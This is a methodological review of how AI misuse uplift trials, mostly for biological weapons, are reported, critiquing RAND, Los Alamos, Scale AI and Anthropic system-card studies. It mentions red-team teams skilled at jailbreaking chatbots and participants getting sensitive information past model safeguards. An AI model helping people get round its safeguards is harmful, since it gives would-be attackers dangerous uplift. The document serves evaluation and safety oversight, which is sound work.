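The main international guidance also does not cover uplift studies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The document covers tests that software can grade. It lists human uplift studies and the interpretation of results as out of scope, and refers readers to RAND.

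RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers the design, implementation, execution and documentation of evaluations of general-purpose AI (GPAI). According to McCaslin and colleagues, its checklist includes preregistering the analysis, stating how the evaluators prompted the model and how much computing power they allowed it, and giving scores for comparison. These suggestions are sensible, but one research institute's preliminary advice is a weak basis for studies that governments may rely on.

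ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a government post for the same network, applies more broadly, to evaluators of every kind. It proposes that they disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 may be no better. The post suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and developers. An uplift study could follow all of this advice without reporting how many people dropped out of each arm.

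Vaccaro and colleagues want safety institutes to run a secure registry for misuse studies. Independent experts would review each study's methods before data collection, and only authorised people could read the plans. This would suit teams that can't post a hazardous protocol on a public site. It would work best if the registry published a minimal public entry for each study, so outsiders would know the study existed.

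### The 33 guidelines for trials of AI access

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which Christopher Kelly and colleagues presented in May 2026, comes closest to filling the gap. It applies to trials of AI access in any field, from programming to medicine, and covers design and analysis as well as reporting. Three of its guidelines are most relevant to the disputes over uplift studies.

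**Researchers should preregister their study and report whether they kept to the plan (guideline 4).** The protocol and analysis plan should be public, with their version history. The final report should separate confirmatory from exploratory analyses, justify every deviation and include a completed CONSORT-AI or SPIRIT-AI checklist. Under other guidelines, a team that changes its primary outcome or scoring should report the results both ways. Active Site would therefore have had to report its results under both the original virus-yield threshold and the lower one.

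**Effect sizes and intervals (guideline 2).** A report should give the effect in its original units, such as points on a 10-point scale, and in a standardized form, such as the gain divided by the standard deviation, so that readers can compare studies that used different scales. It should also include 95% intervals, exact p-values and the smallest effect that would matter in practice, which researchers should choose beforehand.

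**Report the numbers that others need to pool studies (guideline 5).** For scores, these are the average, the standard deviation and the number of people in each arm. For a yes-or-no outcome, the successes and totals are enough. If a second trial had exactly the same results as the invented trial from the first section, combining the two would narrow the interval for the risk ratio from 0.75–6.7 to about 1.04–4.9. Two inconclusive trials would then be evidence of uplift, but only if both had published their counts. (Pooling also misleads if teams publish only the results they like.)

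Several other guidelines address problems specific to AI. Researchers must disclose free access to a developer's model as a form of support. In trials with fewer than 500 people, they should measure participants' expertise and experience with AI before assigning them to arms, and balance the arms on both. They should also list in advance the ways AI might fail to help, such as participants not using it, so that a null result is easier to explain.

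Because the guidelines are general, some are wrong for misuse studies. One suggests giving the control group access to the AI after the trial, which is fair for a writing assistant but reckless for a model with its safeguards removed. Another calls for sharing all study materials, including grading rubrics and prompts, with no exception for hazardous ones. The list of harms to monitor includes loss of skill and over-reliance on AI but omits the risk that participants learn something dangerous.

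Kelly and colleagues state that their framework hasn't been through a systematic community review or a pilot, and there is no evidence yet that studies that follow it are better. They also concede that smaller teams may struggle to meet its requirements. Most of the advice comes from fields with long experience of trials, so a team could safely adopt much of it now. The significance threshold most needs testing before adoption.

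### Is a threshold of 0.005 right for misuse studies?

Kelly and colleagues want p below 0.005 for new claims, but allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per arm.

The case for the stricter threshold is strongest when most of the effects researchers test for don't exist. Suppose researchers run 1,000 trials, each with a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, and AI helps in only 100 of them. At a threshold of 0.05, they would find 90 real effects and 45 false ones, so a third of their significant results would be wrong. At 0.005, they would find only four or five false ones, about 5% of their significant results.

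The price is a larger trial. For a one-sided test of the difference that Active Site planned for (18.8% against 40.4%), the approximate numbers are:

| Significance threshold | Chance of detecting the difference | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 75 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 95 |
| 0.005 | 90% | 130 |
| 0.005 | 95% | 155 |

The guidelines also advise planning for a fairly small effect, 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, when no better estimate is available. With a two-sided test at the 0.005 significance level and 80% power, this requires roughly 170 to 300 people per arm. The median study that Paskov and colleagues examined had 110 people in total.

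A team that can't recruit more people will miss more real effects if it uses a stricter significance threshold. With 75 people per arm, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 cuts the risk of a false alarm from 5% to 0.5%, but raises the risk of missing the planned effect from 10% to 37%. Whether the stricter threshold is better depends on how likely the effect is and how harmful each error would be. If there is a 50% chance that the AI has the effect, the stricter threshold is better only if a false alarm is more than six times as harmful as a miss. If the chance is 10%, it is better unless a miss is more than about one and a half times as harmful as a false alarm.

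In misuse research, missing a real effect is probably far worse than that. Vaccaro and colleagues would therefore keep the significance threshold at 0.05 and aim for 95% power. Detecting the difference that Active Site planned for would then take about 95 people per arm, fewer than the 130 needed at a threshold of 0.005 with 90% power.

Kelly and colleagues soften their rule by grading the strength of evidence, so a p-value of 0.02 would still count as some evidence. But a reader who wants a yes-or-no answer will probably look for the threshold, and a developer with such a result could truthfully report that its model had "not met the field's standard of evidence for uplift".

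The strict threshold of 0.005 would be more useful for claims of safety. Researchers testing whether a model's uplift stays below a tolerable limit start by assuming that it does not. A false positive then means declaring a dangerous model safe, and the strict threshold guards against this more harmful mistake. If 18.8% of people would succeed in either arm and the limit were a gain of 21.6 percentage points, a trial would need roughly 100 people per arm for a 90% chance of ruling out that gain at 0.005. It would be sensible to require stronger evidence from misuse studies before relaxing safeguards than before adding them.

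Romero-Severson and colleagues argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that studies of real uplift can't rely on traditional statistical significance, and they want detailed observations of participants as well as numbers. But people can easily interpret observations to suit themselves, so a team should write down before the study which observations would change its mind.

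### A minimum checklist

Until a dedicated standard exists, a team could combine items from existing standards to cover the essentials. CONSORT's developers recommend submitting the completed checklist with the report and noting where each item appears. This would make omissions easy to spot.

| An uplift report should give | Source |
|---|---|
| The registry, number and date, and where to find the protocol and analysis plan | *CONSORT 2025 statement*, items 2 and 3 |
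| One primary outcome and the smallest effect that would matter, both fixed beforehand | Kelly and colleagues, guideline 26 |
| Every change to the plan, with the reason and the results under both versions | *CONSORT 2025 statement*, item 10; Kelly and colleagues, guidelines 18 and 26 |
| How the team recruited participants, and what it meant by "novice" or "expert" | *STREAM (ChemBio)*, appendix on uplift studies |
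| The AI models, active safeguards and extra tools, and participants' training in using AI | *STREAM (ChemBio)*, appendix on uplift studies |
| The numbers assigned, analysed and excluded in each arm, with reasons | *CONSORT 2025 statement*, item 22 |
| How the team monitored rule-breaking, and what it found | *STREAM (ChemBio)*, appendix on uplift studies |
| For each planned outcome, the results by arm and the effect with its 95% interval and exact p-value | *CONSORT 2025 statement*, item 26; Kelly and colleagues, guidelines 2 and 5 |
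| What the study was too small to show | *STREAM (ChemBio)*, appendix on uplift studies |
| What result would have changed the conclusion, and whether the team registered this in advance | *STREAM (ChemBio)*, results interpretation |
| Funding, free access to models, and who had authority over publication | *CONSORT 2025 statement*, item 5; Kelly and colleagues, guideline 23 |
| Confirmation that an independent party has seen any hazardous details left out | *STREAM (ChemBio)*, rules on sensitive information |

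## How fully have published uplift studies reported their methods and results?

Published misuse uplift studies vary widely in how much they report. All five studies compared below fall short of the minimum checklist, though Active Site's laboratory trial comes close. The other four mention no registration, so readers cannot tell which analyses the researchers chose in advance.

Two of the five studies appear here for the first time. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, tested whether two chatbots helped teams write a plan for a biological attack. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people without biology training a series of computer-based tests. The other three are OpenAI's 2024 study, the Active Site trial and the Los Alamos pilot that Romero-Severson and colleagues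 describe in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*.

In the table, "not stated" means only that the researchers' account is silent. They may still have done the thing.

| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI | Active Site | Romero-Severson and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | Not stated | Not stated | Yes: main question before the start, full plan before unblinding | Not stated | Not stated |
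| Primary outcome named | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Exact statistics and intervals | p-values, no intervals | p-values for some results | Both | Counts only | Interval for the overall result |
| AI models named | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tasks shown | In outline | In outline | Stage by stage | In detail | Described; two of eight tests are public |
| Changes listed | A team added late | Not stated | Yes | A switch of AI model before the main study | Several |
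| Data or code shared | Each team's scores | Data promised, perhaps no longer available | Code, but no participant data | Each participant's results | Not stated |

### RAND's unnamed chatbots

Mouton and colleagues at RAND asked teams of three to play attackers, a method known as red-teaming. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan for one of four fictional scenarios. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, a second also had a chatbot the report calls LLM A, and a third had LLM B. The main comparison therefore covers 12 teams.

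Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored the plans alone, then discussed each plan and scored it again. The primary outcome, viability, is the square root of the product of the average biology score and the average security score, so a plan that is strong on one side and very weak on the other scores poorly.

Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference of −0.22 points (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues give no confidence interval, but they report every team's score, so readers can calculate one. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to differ in spread, reproduces their p-value and gives a 95% interval of about −1.25 to 0.80. For LLM A alone, with four teams in each group, the interval is about −1.8 to 2.0. A two-point gain would be large, since the best of the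 12 plans scored only 5.11. With scores this varied, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 1.4 points.

The missing names matter because the two chatbots behaved differently. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of its teams fell back on ordinary web searches. LLM B answered more readily, but its teams lost time checking its answers. The result for LLM A may reflect one company's filters in the summer of 2023 more than the model's knowledge. Without a name and version, nobody can repeat the test, compare the model with its successors or check whether its filters later changed. RAND may have had contractual or security reasons for leaving the names out, but this is the report's most serious omission for readers.

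### The team that joined late

When the first teams struggled to get useful answers, the researchers added one whose members were skilled at jailbreaking, or getting round a model's safeguards. It used LLM B and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 plans in the study. (The other two extra teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots. They scored 1.25 and 2.12.)

Mouton and colleagues disclosed the problems with that top score. The team started and finished later than the rest, only four experts scored its plan, and those experts did not hold the discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. With half a point taken off, the plan would have come second. The researchers also read the chat logs and concluded that the team succeeded because it read published research carefully, not because of jailbreaking or the chatbot. This is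 useful evidence about one team, but the researchers looked for an explanation after seeing the score.

The main comparison rightly excluded the late team because it had no internet-only counterpart of similar skill. Including it would have raised the chatbot average from 3.30 to 3.52, the same as the internet-only average. Including all three extra teams would have lowered the chatbot average to 3.18, but the main result is null in every case.

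Their account of the random assignment is harder to follow. They write that they randomly assigned all 15 teams to the internet or to one of the chatbots, yet all three extra teams got a chatbot. It would have made little sense to recruit expert jailbreakers and then risk giving them only the internet. They also describe the scoring in detail but don't state whether the experts who did it knew which teams had used AI.

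The conclusion became stronger as it was restated. The report found "no statistically significant difference" between the plans. RAND wrote in its abstract that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Walsh quotes a still stronger version from the time of publication, that language models "do not increase the risk". Twelve written plans can't support that last claim, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that inexperienced participants or the study's design could have produced a null result even if the chatbots were dangerous.

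RAND has since published a very different view of newer models. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. Their paper does not correct the 2024 result, because it covers later models and relies on historical cases instead of a new trial. But a reader who knows only the 2024 headline would have an outdated idea of what RAND's researchers think.

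### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran their pilot at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked at a lab bench. They randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Over three days, each person tried to get common laboratory bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Those who failed could try again.

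The researchers state plainly that the study was too small to give statistically significant results. With five people per arm, a one-sided Fisher's test would have fallen below 0.05 only if at least four more people had succeeded in the AI arm than in the other. They ran no tests, but their counts give these p-values:

| Measure of success | Internet only | Internet plus o1 | One-sided p-value |
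|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.26 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.50 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.50 |

The paper names no primary outcome, so someone who wanted to stress the benefit of AI could quote only the first row. Its methods section defines success as detecting the protein, which suggests that the third row is the main result, but the paper's overall completion figures are the ones in the second row. One person in each arm finished every step but had no detectable protein.

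The text is also inconsistent about the internet arm. It reports that one person succeeded on the first attempt and one more on the second, but then gives a total of three. Readers can resolve the discrepancy because Romero-Severson and colleagues printed a pass or fail for each person at each stage. That table takes less than half a page, and it makes the pilot easier to check than some much larger studies. It was easy to publish because the task was harmless and it identified participants only by number.

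Specialists assisted anyone who got stuck, for instance by helping them write a further prompt, but the paper does not report how often they did so in each arm, which makes this help harder to assess. If they helped the internet arm more, the measured gap between the arms would be too small. Second attempts also differed, since some participants started again from the first day and others resumed on the second.

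Some of the paper's most vivid observations come from a different group, early volunteers who used a version of ChatGPT with video and voice. It kept giving them instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers then switched to o1, which seemed to solve the problem. They disclose the switch but not the number of early volunteers, and they move between the two groups in their discussion. They also disclose that OpenAI provided access to its models and technical assistance from two staff members.

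The researchers correctly conclude that the results are "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring", but the results are equally consistent with no uplift. The pilot is better evidence about how to run such a trial than about o1's effect, and they mainly present it that way.

### Ten novices and 47 programmers

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, studied two groups. Ten people, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered six sets of short questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people, who could program and had scientific or technical backgrounds, took on longer tasks. Most did a single task, either with AI or without it.

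According to the abstract, novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), not a ratio of accuracies. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.4. The body of the paper labels the interval correctly, but the abstract and the summary that Zhang and colleagues published on Scale AI's website do not. The error is modest here because accuracy was low. If accuracy had risen from 50% to 80%, the odds ratio would have been 4, but people would have been only 1.6 times as accurate.

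The paper mentions no registration and names no primary outcome among its eight sets of tests. This matters less than it might, because the effect is large and the AI group did better on seven of the eight sets. Choosing a favorable outcome could hardly have produced that pattern by itself. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, and it depends on details that the paper leaves unclear.

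One of these is how the analysis dealt with repeated answers from the same people. According to the paper's appendix, most short questions had two participants each, but it is unclear whether that means two in total or two per condition. The ten novices therefore gave either about 390 answers or about twice that many. Answers from the same person tend to be similar (clustering), so 390 answers from ten people provide less information about novices in general than one answer from each of 390 people. An analysis that ignores clustering will usually give too narrow an interval. Zhang and colleagues describe models that account for it in their study of participants' written comments, but they do not appear to state which model produced the 4.16.

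A ten-row table of each novice's accuracy with and without AI would largely resolve whether AI improved their accuracy. If all ten did better with AI, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 1,024. Readers could also see whether everyone gained or a few people gained a lot.

These ten were not randomly assigned to conditions. A shared spreadsheet set each person's starting condition, and the conditions then alternated, so participants could know which came next when they picked a task. Their choice was limited, because a rule sent them to whichever test had the fewest completed tasks. The programmers were randomly assigned, but their groups were small. On the coding task with the largest gap, the average scores were 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without. These match 7 successes out of 9 and 1 out of 6, which would add up to the 15 participants listed for that task. If that is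 how the scores arose, the one-sided p-value is 0.035, which is much weaker evidence than the two averages alone would suggest.

### Comparisons that need more detail

The abstract also reports that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. On the virology and pathogen tests, where the paper gives scores for both groups, the novices had up to an hour and a half, so some of their advantage may have come from the extra time. The abstract doesn't mention this difference, and the paper gives the experts' limit in its methods section and the novices' in an appendix.

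The finding on safeguards has a bigger problem. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In the body, the same 89.6% "provided no indication of difficulty". A language model flagged participants' comments that described trouble with safeguards, and the paper counts everyone else as having had none. The suggested topics for those comments included unhelpful or frustrating answers but not safeguards or refusals, so some people may have run into refusals and written about something else.

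The 89.6% figure does not seem to be a share of people, either. The table behind it refers to 57 participants, but its figures for the AI condition fit a base of 77 (69 out of 77 is 89.6%), and those for the condition without AI fit a base of 68. Zhang and colleagues may have counted each person once for every test they took. The table also lists "LLM refusal" for 22% of the group without AI, but the published codebook does not define that label.

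The study's rule for excluding data is also puzzling. The analysis of comments included only questions with at least ten responses from at least five people, and only tests with at least eight such questions. The short tests had one or two participants per question, and the long ones had 15 participants but no more than three tasks, so the rule, read literally, would exclude every test in the study. "Question" may mean something else here, but the paper does not explain it.

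In other respects the reporting is good. Zhang and colleagues disclose that Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the study and that 11% of participants used it. They ended one test early after some participants found its questions online. They also report leaving a required section out of the instructions for one long task, so people and models faced different marking criteria. The staff who collected the data could not see most of the answers, and saw no results until the end. These disclosures make the study more credible, and a registered plan would have let readers check whether they were complete.

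### Mistakes and corrections

Readers need to be able to see how a study has changed since publication. Zhang and colleagues have released at least two versions of their paper. The summary on Scale AI's website links to the first version and gives the same estimate (4.16) and interval as the second, so the headline result did not change. But the second version does not list its changes, so readers must compare the texts line by line to find them.

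Several small mistakes are visible in the published texts:

- Mouton and colleagues give 36 biological attacks out of 209,706 terrorist attacks as 0.0001%. The correct figure is about 0.017%.
- They also give one of the inexperienced teams a biology score of 3.00 and a viability score of 1.25. Together these would require a security score of about 0.5, on a scale that starts at 1.
- Zhang and colleagues refer readers to a graph showing that their result holds on the tests with expert scores, but the graph with that number shows one virology task.
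- Paskov and colleagues report that 16 of the 53 experts they approached took part, and call this 32.08%. It is 30.2%, while 17 of 53 would be 32.08%.

None of these errors changes a main conclusion. The second could be found only because RAND printed both scores. Teams that publish more will therefore tend to have more of their mistakes noticed, and it would be unfair to hold that against them. For such errors, a dated note at the top of the online version with the old and new figures is enough. A change that affects a headline result also requires correcting the abstract and any summary on the organisation's website, since many people read nothing else.

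A reanalysis should leave the original result visible as well, as Rodriguez and colleagues did when they recoded part of the Active Site trial.

### Trials of cyber misuse

All five studies in the table concern biology. Trials of whether AI helps people attack computer systems need to report the same things, and also need to describe their test environment. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed was working on a cybersecurity study in which volunteers stood in for attackers. The team's main worry was whether its practice networks were realistic enough for any measured uplift to mean much. A report on such a trial should therefore include how many machines the environment contained, whether anyone was defending them, and which tools both arms had. A team can usually give these details without publishing a working attack.

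The same practitioner found that a model had changed while the team was designing its experiment. At first the publicly available models could run code and install software. Later the same model refused more requests, and the team had no access to the earlier version. In a three-month trial, people who started in the first week might in effect use a different tool from people who started in the last week.

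If an AI product changes during a study, the report should give the model's version as well as its name, the dates on which participants used it and, if possible, the weekly refusal rate. If everyone in the AI arm went through the change at the same time, the comparison between arms is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If some people finished before the change and others started after it, the team should also report their results separately.

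Government trials have no obvious reason to be less open than private ones when the task is harmless. Los Alamos works on nuclear weapons, but its pilot report names the model, describes the materials and gives every participant's results. Researchers who use classified information would have to publish less, but they could still state how many people took part and what the primary outcome was.

### What the missing studies can tell us

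Some uplift studies are unpublished, so readers cannot assess them. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, nine had been published, four were under review and three were unlikely to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. A literature search could not have shown that these unpublished studies exist.

This sample does not show how common unpublished uplift studies are. Three of the 16 studies (19%) were unpublished, not counting four under review. If those four never come out, the share will be 44%. Even if the 16 were a random sample of all uplift studies, the 95% interval around 19% would run from about 4% to 46%. They were not a random sample, because the researchers began with people they found through a literature review, then asked those people to suggest others. Someone who has published a study is easier to find this way than someone who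 has not.

Only one of the 16 interviewees worked for an AI company, despite repeated invitations to others, and only one worked for a government. Paskov and colleagues suspect that disclosure rules kept company staff from taking part. Companies and governments also seem the most likely to run trials that they never publish, so the true share of unpublished studies is probably higher than 19%.

The interviews also cannot show whether misuse studies are more likely to go unpublished. Seven of the 16 dealt with misuse, but the paper does not report how many of the three unlikely to be published were misuse studies.

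The most important gap is that the paper does not report what the three studies found. The reasons given for withholding them concerned secrecy, not their results. Selective reporting would distort the evidence if teams published reassuring trials and held back alarming ones, or the reverse. Security concerns are more likely to arise when a trial finds that AI does help, so even sincere caution could make the published record more reassuring than the full set of trials. A company may also see little point in publishing a small trial that found nothing, which could have the opposite effect.

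The interviews also reveal problems with published studies. One practitioner complained that readers often can't tell from a developer's report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or drew up a detailed plan. Developers could give these details in one sentence, and disclosing them is rarely dangerous.

Another practitioner pointed out that a contract can guarantee researchers the right to publish. Paskov and colleagues add that this depends on bargaining power, since a team that needs a developer's model may have to accept the developer's terms. The best time to agree on publication rights is before the trial starts, when neither side knows which side the results will favor. The contract could guarantee at least a short public record with the study's title, its primary outcome, the number of participants and the reason for withholding anything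 else.

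## What do AI developers disclose about their own uplift trials?

Developers report some uplift trials in system cards, the documents on testing and safety that they publish with new models. Anthropic's cards describe who took part, how long they had and how they scored on average. The cards include much less information about how precise the results are, or whether the company chose its threshold for concern before seeing the results.

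The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic had reported such a trial. It recorded none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI, although OpenAI had described human trials of two older models in 2024. Anthropic has reported more trials since, so its model cards show how one company's disclosure has changed.

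### Three trials in two cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes one trial, in which people wrote a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic describes two more in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists wrote a protocol for a difficult virology procedure in one and planned a catastrophic biological scenario in the other.

| | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Mythos Preview, protocol trial | Mythos Preview, planning trial |
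|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Contractors, elsewhere called novices, in groups of 8–10 | PhD-level biologists: 6 with internet only, 10 with Claude Opus 4.6, 12 with Mythos Preview | Ten PhD-level biologists, all with the model |
| Time allowed | Up to two days | 16 hours, spread over three days | Up to 16 hours |
| Outcome | Percentage score for the plan | Critical failures, out of 18 | Experts' judgement of the plan |
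| Grading | Deloitte, with a detailed rubric | A 96-point rubric, graders not named | Several outside experts |
| Uncertainty | A "±" figure, not defined | Averages and some individual results in the text | No scores in the text |
| Threshold for concern | Above 2.8 times the control score; serious at 5 times | An average below 1.8 failures with AI | One plan both much improved by the model and workable |
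| Threshold set beforehand | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic does not mention registration, random assignment or blinded graders for any of the three studies. It calls the planning trial an uplift trial but does not mention a comparison group without AI, so readers learn how good the plans were but not how much the model improved them.

### Working through the Claude Opus 4 figures

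People without AI scored 25% ± 13% on average, those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, and those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%. Anthropic reports the uplift as 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Dividing the printed averages gives 2.52 and 1.68, which matches Anthropic's figures within rounding.

The thresholds are harder to reconstruct. In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated uplift of 2.8 times or less as acceptable and associated significant additional risk with uplift of at least 5 times, or "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. The control group averaged 25%, so the 2.8-times threshold corresponds to a score of 70%, seven points above the Opus 4 group's score. The 5-times threshold corresponds to 125%, which is impossible if the scale ends at 100%.

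Anthropic does not define "raw uplift". If the term means the gap between the two groups' scores, no model could have reached the 0.8 threshold, because the largest possible gap was 75 percentage points. If it means the score of the group with AI, the threshold was 80% and a better model could have crossed it. Without a definition, readers can't tell whether any possible result would have counted as significant additional risk.

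The biggest obstacle is the "±". It could be the standard deviation of the individual scores. It could be the standard error, which describes how precisely the trial measured each average. Or it could be the margin of a 95% confidence interval. Assuming nine people per group, each working alone, these are the approximate 95% intervals for the uplift:

| If "±" means | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
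| Standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| 95% margin | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

For Opus 4, the interval includes 2.8 however it is interpreted. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, and released the model with them as a precaution. That conclusion was sound, even though the trial's estimate of 2.53 was below the 2.8 threshold.

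The definition of "±" matters more for Sonnet 4, because Anthropic wrote that the results suggest this model does not meet the ASL-3 bar, and released it under the weaker standard. The trial alone supports that conclusion only if "±" is a standard deviation, and even then only narrowly. Under the other two definitions, the data are compatible with uplift above 2.8.

Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 98.43% ± 0.30% of clearly harmful requests. The ± there can't mean a standard deviation, because yes-or-no results at that rate would have a standard deviation of about 12 points. If the card uses the symbol consistently, one of the less reassuring readings is more likely, but different teams may have written the two sections.

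Besides the trial, Anthropic relied on expert probing and automated tests, in which Sonnet 4 was clearly weaker than Opus 4. It also disclosed that the Sonnet 4 participants had used an earlier version of the model that was "likely less capable", which makes the trial's low figure for Sonnet 4 less trustworthy. Anthropic expected further testing not to change its decision.

Defining "±" in one sentence and giving the three exact group sizes would remove most of this uncertainty. Listing the 24 to 30 individual scores would remove nearly all of it, and neither disclosure would give an attacker any useful information.

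The comparison with the previous model has a similar gap. Anthropic reports an uplift of 1.53 times for Claude Sonnet 3.7 under Deloitte's "updated rubric", but not the figure under the old rubric or how the rubric changed. The earlier plans needed regrading, because otherwise a difference between models might only reflect a difference in grading. Reporting both figures would have shown how sensitive the measure is to the rubric.

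Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how uplift on a written plan translates into real danger. Its best estimates come from a probabilistic model, which it mentions in the card but does not describe. A threshold also needs a time frame. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that studies often conflate how well people use an AI now with how well they might use it a few years after its launch. Uplift of 2.53 times could be tolerable today but worrying if it is likely to grow over the next few years as people get better at using the model.

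### What the Mythos Preview card adds

The 2026 protocol trial is easier to follow because Anthropic gives the exact size of each group and the maximum number of failures. It also warns that the groups using Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had three days to complete their 16 hours, while those in an earlier Opus 4.5 trial had four. This difference helps explain why people with the newer Opus 4.6 averaged more critical failures (6.6) than people with Opus 4.5 (5.6).

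Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the threshold for notable capability was an average below 1.8. Anthropic reports enough detail for readers to check how firmly the trial excluded an average that low. The best protocol had two critical failures, and all but two participants had at least four. With 12 participants averaging 4.3, the standard deviation could be at most about 2.5. Even at that maximum, a 95% interval for the average would run from roughly 2.7 to 5.9, well above 1.8.

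Anthropic writes that people with Mythos Preview produced "significantly better" protocols than the internet-only control group, but it names no statistical test and gives no p-value in the text, so readers can't check the claim. The control group had six people, so the choice of test could matter. Anthropic claims only that the protocols were better "on average" than those produced with Opus 4.6. That difference of 2.3 failures would be significant in a two-sided t-test if the standard deviation in each group were below about 2.6, which is plausible, but readers can't confirm it from the averages.

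The threshold has changed since 2025 and now applies only to people with AI, so it no longer depends on the control group. This is reasonable if the concern is what someone can achieve with the model, whether or not the model is the cause. But a group of stronger biologists could meet the threshold even with a useless model, so it is important to describe participants' experience in more detail than "PhD-level".

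### A newer card without a controlled trial

In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with and without safeguards, Anthropic reports no controlled uplift trial among its biological results. It relies instead on expert ratings, automated tests and a defensive planning exercise. The exercise paired five biologists with specialists in using language models, and graders compared plant disease specialists with generalists. Every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure uplift, although seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it.

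The card leaves it unclear whether a trial took place. Its list of methods includes "expert red teaming and uplift trials", but the text that follows describes experts probing the model and rating the help they received. "Uplift trials" may be a loose name for this work, or Anthropic may have run a trial and left out the results. The summary also says that all the evaluations used the final version of the model, but according to the detailed account, participants generally used an earlier one.

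Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that "do not push the frontier", because the trials are unlikely to change its risk assessment. It already treats its recent models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons and applies safeguards accordingly, so a trial confirming this would change little. The argument is weaker for the question of whether Mythos 5.1 could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, where Anthropic concluded that the model could not.

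An outside commentary, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with that conclusion but criticises the evidence for it. The judgement depends heavily on a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three assessed chemical weapons. One of the three gave the model the lowest possible score for usefulness, while the other two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert. The reviewers could see this disagreement because Anthropic plotted each expert's rating, which would also have improved the report of its 2025 trial. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological findings, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to test for other risks.

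Anthropic publishes corrections to its system cards. The Opus 4 card opens with a dated list of changes, including a correction of wrong figures for a coding test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 appeared on 9 June, and two days later the company listed several corrections, including one to its description of a results chart. Anthropic could add a definition of "±" to the 2025 card in the same way.

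### How developers report their benchmarks

A systematic comparison of developers' reports covers benchmarks but excludes uplift trials. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, published in October 2025, checked three reports from that spring against the STREAM standard: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

At least one report fully or partly met 16 of 23 criteria, and none met the other seven. (STREAM's full list of 28 includes alternatives, such as separate items for human and automated grading.) Individual benchmarks scored lower. The best-documented benchmark in Anthropic's report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the best-documented one in Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. One of OpenAI's benchmarks met 11 of 20, and another met 8 of 22.

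The companies often omitted different things, so each could improve by copying the others. On a virology test that all three used, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. No report included a sample question, fully described how testers got the best performance from the model, or stated concretely what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would decide if some results were above them and others below.

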